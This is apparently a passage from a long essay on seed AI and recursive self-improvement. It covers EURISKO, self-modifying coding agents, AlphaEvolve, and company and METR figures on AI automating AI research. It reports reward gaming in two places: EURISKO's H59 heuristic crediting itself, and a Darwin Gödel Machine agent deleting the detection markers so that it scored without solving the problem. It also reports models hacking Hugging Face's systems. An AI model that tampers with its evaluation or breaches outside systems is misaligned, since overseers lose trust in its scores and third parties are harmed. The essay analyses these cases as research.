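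By 1987, Lenat and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum also thought that such programs needed a huge amount of everyday knowledge before they could discover much. Cyc was Lenat's attempt to supply that knowledge. This view moved him closer to the critics who think that a mind depends mostly on what other minds have learned.

Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, complained that nobody had tested these explanations. In *Lenat's AM program* (Dietterich, 1987), he suggested that AM's basic operations led to so many interesting concepts that the heuristics hardly mattered. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, had already rediscovered many of the concepts, from addition to logarithms, by applying a set of operations to everything in turn. If Dietterich was right, AM's early success is poor evidence that a program can direct its own research.

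### The recovered source code

Lenat kept EURISKO's code to himself and later said he no longer had a copy. In November 2023, a few months after his death, a programmer who uses the name White_Flame found files for AM, EURISKO and Traveller in a public archive of Stanford's old computers. The archive had kept them behind a password while Lenat was alive. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that another enthusiast has since run EURISKO "with almost no changes" on a revived version of its original Lisp system. *eurisko lives*, a post on a Traveller forum, says the people working on the code promised to release the Traveller material later.

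The recovery shows that EURISKO was a working program and makes Dietterich's kind of experiment possible. Someone could run the fleet design with the heuristics fixed, or let it run for 1,300 hours without deleting anything. Lenat's share of the work would be harder to reproduce, because he made his decisions each morning using judgment that the program does not contain.

### Rewriting the code around a language model

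Most changes to a long program break it, which was one of EURISKO's worst problems. A language model trained on large amounts of human code is much better at proposing changes that run. Recent self-modifying systems therefore use a language model to rewrite the scaffold around it. Developers can test a new scaffold in hours, whereas changing the model itself means training it again, which takes suitable data and far more computing power.

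In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues built an early self-modifying program, the Self-Taught Optimizer. It began with a short program, the "improver", which took another program, asked a language model for several better versions, and returned the one that scored highest. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to improve, and scored each new version by how well it improved other programs. With GPT-4 as the model, the improver got better over several rounds, arrived at known search methods such as genetic algorithms, and also did better on tasks not used to score it. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it got worse. The result depended on the language model, which the system could not change, so Zelikman and colleagues did not call it full recursive self-improvement.

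*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, describes a coding agent that edits its own scaffold. It drops the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires and tests each change instead. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. The parent examines records of problems it failed to solve and chooses an improvement to its own code.
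3. It writes the change, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming problems. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Keeping weaker agents turned out to be useful, because some ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than the agents they came from.

Over 80 rounds, the agents went from solving 20 per cent of problems to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test made from real faults in open-source software. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, they went from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of the whole, to make more precise edits, and to try several solutions and choose among them.

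Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with self-improvement switched off, so that the original agent made every change. Scores still rose, but they levelled off below those of the full system. This is direct evidence of the feedback that a seed AI needs, because improved agents were better at making further improvements. The scaffolds also raised scores when the researchers swapped in other language models, and changes found on one set of programming problems helped on the other. However, all of these tasks involved writing code.

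The run ended after a set number of rounds, so it does not show whether the gains would have stalled. But the run started from a poor scaffold. Anthropic had already reported 49 per cent on the verified version of SWE-bench for the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a simple scaffold its engineers wrote. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore roughly caught up with human designers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported about 81 per cent for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and most of that further gain came from the model. These results fit Ord's expectation that rewriting the scaffold alone will not lead to a takeoff.

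### Programs that change how they change

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter its archive or the rule for choosing parents. Later systems were designed to choose parents better or to give the program control over more of the process.

According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine selects which agents to build on by judging each one's whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. An agent that solves many problems may still write poor successors. Suppose agent A solves 50 per cent of the problems and its successors solve 48 to 50 per cent, while agent B solves 45 per cent and its successors solve 52 to 57 per cent. A system that selects only by each parent's own score will keep building on A. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its scaffold, especially its tools, while working on a task.

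Two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents (2026), can edit the procedure they use to edit themselves. Gödel Agent replaces parts of its own program while it runs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that both systems made gains in more than one field. EURISKO had failed at this kind of self-editing because every change to its control procedure went wrong. In this respect, the newer programs come closest to Yudkowsky's definition of a seed AI, although they still rely on a language model that people trained.

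*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* calls these systems "fully open-ended". *Beyond Fixed Representations* is more cautious, because self-modifying discovery systems have no general way to invent and check the standards they use to judge new ideas. A program that can rewrite all its methods may still depend on its makers to decide what counts as an improvement.

### AlphaEvolve and the model underneath

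AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, mostly improves other programs. A user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores the results. Google's Gemini models propose changes, and AlphaEvolve keeps a database of the better versions and builds on them. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969 requires. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered about 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity.

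AlphaEvolve made a calculation that Google uses to train Gemini 23 per cent faster, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, it slightly improved the training of the model its own successor would use. The Self-Taught Optimizer and the Darwin Gödel Machine did not improve the training of the models they used.

A gain of 1 per cent is small. If each round saved another 1 per cent, halving the training time would take 69 rounds. DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that each round took months. Faster training lets Google's engineers run more experiments, but they still decide what the next model should be and how to train it.

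### Whether one agent is improving itself

All of these programs began with a great deal that they had not made.

| System | Knowledge supplied | Test supplied | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO (Traveller) | 146 concepts, general heuristics and a starting fleet | A battle simulator and Lenat's judgment | 1,300 hours on desktop Lisp machines |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | GPT-4 or another language model | Tasks with automatic scores | Repeated calls to the model |
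| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the SWE-bench run | SWE-bench and Polyglot | About $22,000 for a SWE-bench run |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini models | A scoring program from each user | Google's data centres |

During its 80 rounds, the Darwin Gödel Machine chose and wrote its own changes, and no one removed its bad ideas every morning as Lenat had with Eurisko. This shows that a program can substantially improve its own scaffold without further human design work.

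The Darwin Gödel Machine is less clearly a single agent. Its archive holds many agents, and the best one descends from a series of different parents. But they all use the same language model and try to raise the same score, and they do not divide the work as specialists do. The system as a whole is one program with one goal. Keeping many attempts gives it variety, which provides some of the protection against bad assumptions that Hall expected from a community. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) moves closer to a community by letting agents share their experience, so that a new agent can learn from several lines of descent.

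The organisation argument is stronger when applied to the language model. The model generates almost every change in these systems, and a large organisation trained it on text by millions of people. Once the model stops producing better scaffolds, the program needs a new model, and none of these programs can build one. To answer the critics, a self-modifying system would also have to improve its model repeatedly without relying on its makers.

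### Choosing worthwhile goals and tests

A program that can rewrite how it evaluates itself may corrupt the evaluation. One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat was excited until he found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. Heuristics could tamper in the same way with any safeguard in code they could edit, so he prevented them from editing a small part of the program.

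The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a similar fault more than forty years later. In a side experiment, the researchers asked it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. They detected these claims with markers in the agents' records. One agent removed the markers, against its instructions, and scored highly without solving the problem.

Preventing the program from changing how it is judged stops some of this cheating, but it also ties the program to goals that its makers chose. Lenat saw a related limit in simulators. A program that experiments in a simulation of Newton's physics may rediscover Newton's laws, but not Einstein's. An AI that designs its successors would likewise need new tests as it improved, because a test that it always passes can no longer be used to compare designs.

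Vincent Herrmann and Jürgen Schmidhuber see choosing what to learn next as a main obstacle to self-improvement. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026), they describe a cycle in which a system learns from data or tasks, uses what it has learned to create new ones, and then learns from those. They think researchers have largely mastered the learning step. Creating new tasks is harder, because each one has to be unfamiliar but still learnable. A language model trained carelessly on its own output gets worse, which researchers call model collapse.

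Simple measures of interest do not solve the problem of choosing what to study. A program that seeks out whatever it predicts badly may watch the random flicker of an untuned television forever, because it can never learn to predict the next picture. A better measure is how much the program improves by studying something. But the program can measure this only after studying it, and it does not have the computing time to study everything. It could try to learn to predict its own progress, but each example might require a full training run, and it may now learn nothing from a task that it learned a lot from last month.

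Some systems use a language model to pick out interesting tasks. This works in practice because the model has learned human opinions about what is worth doing. But Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that what helps a person learn may not help a machine with different knowledge. They also doubt that such a model could identify a promising direction in a field that people have never explored.

They therefore ask whether past progress can predict future progress, and measure progress by compression. The length of the shortest program that produces some data x within r steps is

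Kʳ(x)

As r grows, this length stays the same or falls. With little time, a program can do no better than list the first million digits of π, so they look random. With more time, a short program can calculate them, and the length drops sharply. Each sharp drop represents a discovery about the data. The system has to estimate from the drops so far whether more time will bring another.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the chance of another drop falls exponentially with the time since the last one. If it halved with every week without progress, for example, it would be about 3 per cent of its original value after five such weeks. The expected progress also depends on what we assume about the source of the data, and is much greater if simple programs tend to produce it. Experiments with three very simple kinds of computer agreed with the theory.

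This gives a program a rule for deciding when to move on, but the rule is about averages. Lenat had noticed that research fields often stagnate and then recover after a lucky discovery. He concluded that a program that drops every topic as soon as progress slows will make only superficial discoveries, so he designed EURISKO to stay with a topic longer. A seed AI would face the same choice with far more at stake, since a better way of designing minds might appear only after a long period without results.

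A community of agents faces the same problem. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that having agents judge one another's work only spreads the decision among them, because each agent still has to guess which work will lead to further progress. A group can reduce the risk by pursuing several directions at once, but so can a single program that keeps an archive of different attempts.

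## Who builds new AI systems today

None of the self-modifying programs built the language model it ran on. Large companies build those models, and since 2025 their own AI systems have done a rapidly growing share of the work.

### The small team that never built it

In 2001 the Singularity Institute expected a small private team to write a seed AI, guided by a theory of how minds work. The companies behind today's leading models built them without such a theory, by giving a general learning procedure enormous amounts of text and computing power.

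*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes in unusual detail how Meta built one such system. The largest model has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need almost 90,000 years to read it all. Meta trained the model on up to 16,000 chips at once. The paper credits more than 500 people, not including the Nvidia engineers who designed the chips or the millions of people who wrote the text. AI also did a little of the work, since an earlier model, Llama 2, helped judge which web pages were worth learning from.

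The Chinese company DeepSeek spent much less. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training at $5.6 million, excluding salaries and earlier research and experiments. If the final training took a tenth of DeepSeek's research computing, the share that Cunningham and colleagues cite for OpenAI, the computing alone would have cost about $56 million. The Singularity Institute could not pay for one small programming team, whereas by June 2026 Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at almost $1 trillion.

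The order of events also differed from the forecast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks that take about an hour and a half. Yet until February 2025, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's code. People had done almost all the work of bringing the models to that level, whereas a seed AI would have done much of it itself.

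This is strong evidence against the prediction that general AI would arrive through seed AI. It is weaker evidence that a seed AI is impossible, because nobody has built the complete but weak mind that Yudkowsky's 2002 design starts from.

### How advocates revised their view

The best-known reassessment appeared on 12 June 2022. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, outlined and edited it, and his colleague Rob Bensinger wrote it out in full. Soares, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, said the big change in his thinking over the past decade was that humans might "fumble their way to AGI that can do crazy stuff" before it did much self-improvement. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with a range of abilities as broad as a person's.)

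According to Soares, the older forecast seemed reasonable in 2003 because no approach to AI worked very well, which suggested that researchers would first have to understand intelligence. They could then write a small, clean program and leave the hard work of improvement to it. Instead, researchers gained little understanding and found that they could produce a lot of intelligence with comparatively brute-force methods.

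He accepted that MIRI had been slow to see how far deep learning, the training of large neural networks, might go. In January 2015 he gave deep learning only a 10 to 40 per cent chance of leading all the way to AGI. He credited Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, with better early predictions.

But Soares did not give up the argument for recursive self-improvement. He said Yudkowsky's main purpose had been to persuade people that AI could far surpass humans, at a time when many denied it or expected economic growth to go on as usual. Seed AI, he said, was only Yudkowsky's top guess about how this would happen. Soares thought Go programs had since supported the main claim, because they far surpassed people without redesigning themselves. He still saw a decent chance that self-improvement would matter early on. He also thought an AI with a large, untidy mind might learn to build dangerous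 nanotechnology before it learned to understand itself.

A reader objected that this account plays down how central seed AI had been, since the Singularity Institute had intended to build one. The institute's plans support that objection. Soares's distinction is still useful, because AI could far surpass people even if no program ever gets there by improving itself from a low level. Hall and Hanson also accept that AI will far surpass people, so a defender of seed AI who retreats to that claim has conceded much of Hall and Hanson's case. A Go program that becomes superhuman under a fixed learning procedure shows that self-redesign is sometimes unnecessary, but it is no evidence that self-redesign works.

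### What the companies measure

Almost everything known about AI's share of the work comes from the companies that sell AI. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that scores on standard tests may not reflect how much work AI takes over in practice. One measure they propose is the share of research spending that goes on capital, such as computers, which should rise if machines are replacing researchers.

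Anthropic has published the most figures. All of those below are its own.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 | 8, second quarter of 2026 |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 |
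| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

#### Merged code

The first measure covers only lines that engineers have merged into the company's production code. It probably understates Claude's share of those lines, because the records have gaps and other software generated some of the lines not credited to Claude. But a share of lines is different from a share of the work. An engineer may spend a day deciding what a program should do and then have Claude write it in ten minutes, and every line would count as Claude's.

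Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code and not its quality. Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. If it takes half of the engineer's time and AI makes that half eight times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times as fast.

As Claude produced more code at Anthropic, the people reviewing it became a bottleneck. The company now has another copy of Claude read every proposed change, and estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. So AI is also starting to do the work that had been the bottleneck. Employees still come up with far more ideas and new tools than the company can pursue.

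Employees estimate a larger benefit than outsiders do. The fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 staff, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a low-confidence guess that the effect was more like having every employee work 1.55 times as fast. In informal polls that October, some estimates reached 12 times, according to Infobae, but METR gave them very little weight.

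#### The training-code task

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

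The comparison between models is fair because the task stays the same. But Anthropic says the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. When AlphaEvolve worked on code that Google's engineers had already tuned, it cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

#### Work that Claude "leads"

The fourth measure comes from an index that Anthropic introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. Raj describes the two most relevant levels in *AI is now building AI*. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a brief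 instruction while a person supervises.

In August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. About two-thirds was at AL3, where people direct the AI closely, 26 per cent was at AL4, and none was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that to reach AL5, an AI would have to identify a problem, decide what work it needed, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

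Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is probably too large to come from rating errors alone, but someone else using the same scale might get quite different numbers.

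Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. How much more research they can do than one agent depends on how well the work divides. If the parallel exponent λ were 0.5, they would do only about 173 times as much.

People cannot watch so many agents, so a person supervising at AL4 seldom checks each step. An automatic monitor checks each action before an agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 20,000 out of more than a billion. A second system flags about 100,000 records a week for further automatic review, and about 50 cases a week reach a human.

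### Following a goal and choosing one

In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which agents carried out a whole research project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much the researchers closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing.

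The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. This makes the project better evidence for the copying reply than the port of Bun, which had existing code to follow. It still doesn't show whether teamwork helped, because Anthropic does not report how a single agent would have done with the same 800 hours. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

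Another test measured judgment during research. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers with the person's choice. It rated the answer from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, as better than the person's choice 51 per cent of the time, and the answer from Mythos Preview as better 64 per cent of the time.

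In these cases, the person had chosen badly. In another 127 cases, where the person's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The models are getting better at spotting poor decisions, but the test does not show that they could direct the research themselves.

OpenAI is also trying to automate its research. In October 2025 it announced the goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. An intern normally works on problems that someone else has chosen, so people would still choose the problems if OpenAI reached the first goal. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI posted an update on this work in early September 2026. In the update, the company also said it had paused some training after its models hacked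 the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

Anthropic accepts that Claude is still much weaker at choosing goals than at pursuing them, but argues that this gap may matter less than it seems. Big new ideas arrive years apart, and between them AI advances mostly by small steps, in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Agents are good at this kind of work. If people kept only the 5 per cent of the work that is choosing directions, and machines did the rest instantly, research could go up to twenty times as fast. But this assumes that choosing directions would take no longer with twenty times as many results to judge, and the company's surplus of unpursued ideas suggests that it would take longer.

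### Whether AI has doubled the pace

If AI does so much of the work, Anthropic should be improving its models faster. In August 2026, the company said that AI had significantly sped up its research but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Its estimates then rose, from a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 in September to 1.7 times in the one for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

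In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's figure was higher than the one for Haiku partly because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

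The result depends on which models and methods one uses. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. Infobae adds that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

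METR's estimate of a doubling is consistent with what Anthropic said in August. Anthropic compared its research with and without AI, whereas METR compared the present with the past, whatever caused the change. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase and the pace without it would now be 1.2, so AI makes research about 1.7 times as fast. If the pace had actually tripled, the same calculation would give about 2.1 times. On METR's central estimate, AI had not yet doubled the pace, but the uncertainty is wide enough that it may have.

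Anthropic treats a dramatic acceleration as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the threshold for dramatic acceleration has now been crossed too.

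Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to determine. In the same statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he summarised METR's view that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. He promised a report with the company's own analysis within weeks.

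### A company of people and agents

A defender of seed AI can find much encouragement in these figures. Claude helps to build its successors, each successor helps more than the last, and development appears to have sped up as a result. Good and Yudkowsky described this kind of feedback. Models also learn partly from their own judgment. Since 2022, Anthropic has had models criticise and revise their answers according to written principles, then trained them on the revisions.

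But people write the principles, choose the training procedure and decide whether the new model is better. In October 2025 Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, denied that the company had self-improving AI and described "AI that improves bits of the next AI" (quoted in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*). In Yampolskiy's terms this is an indirect form of recursive self-improvement. Claude can read and improve the code that trains a model, but no one, including Claude, understands most of what Claude's parameters do, so it does not know its own design in the way Yudkowsky's definition requires.

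The organisation argument better explains how the models came to exist. They needed a company's money, other firms' chips and text by millions of people, and no lone program reached the same level on its own. Hall comes closest to describing the present arrangement, because he expected rapid self-improvement only once there was a community of AIs able to do research. Chollet's expectation of roughly linear progress looks weaker after METR's finding, although one year of faster growth on one company's index does not refute it.

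The organisation that builds a new AI system now includes thousands of copies of a few closely related models, which should trouble critics who say that one agent cannot build something far smarter than its makers. The copies take on different tasks, review one another's code and share their findings, so one line of programs largely supplies its own division of labour. Chiang doubted that a fast programmer locked in a room would achieve much, but Anthropic's agents work inside a laboratory, with access to its computers and its staff's knowledge. If people's share of the work keeps shrinking, critics will have to say which human contribution the machines cannot replace. The evidence so far suggests that it is choosing problems and judging results.

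Anthropic's secrecy is also a problem for the critics. The company removed evidence from METR's report because it could help other developers go faster. Hanson expected a project to lose more than it gained by keeping its methods secret, and Anthropic evidently disagrees. But its rivals are close behind and may be hiding useful methods of their own.

A defender of seed AI faces the opposite difficulty, because the feedback involves the whole company. Without AI, Anthropic would still improve its models at about 60 per cent of its present pace, according to METR's central figures. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the agents without the people. Clark thinks the people could soon become unnecessary. In May 2026 he put the chance that an AI would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Even then, an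 organisation of thousands of people and agents would have built the first program able to do this, and that program would start far above the modest level from which a seed AI was meant to grow.
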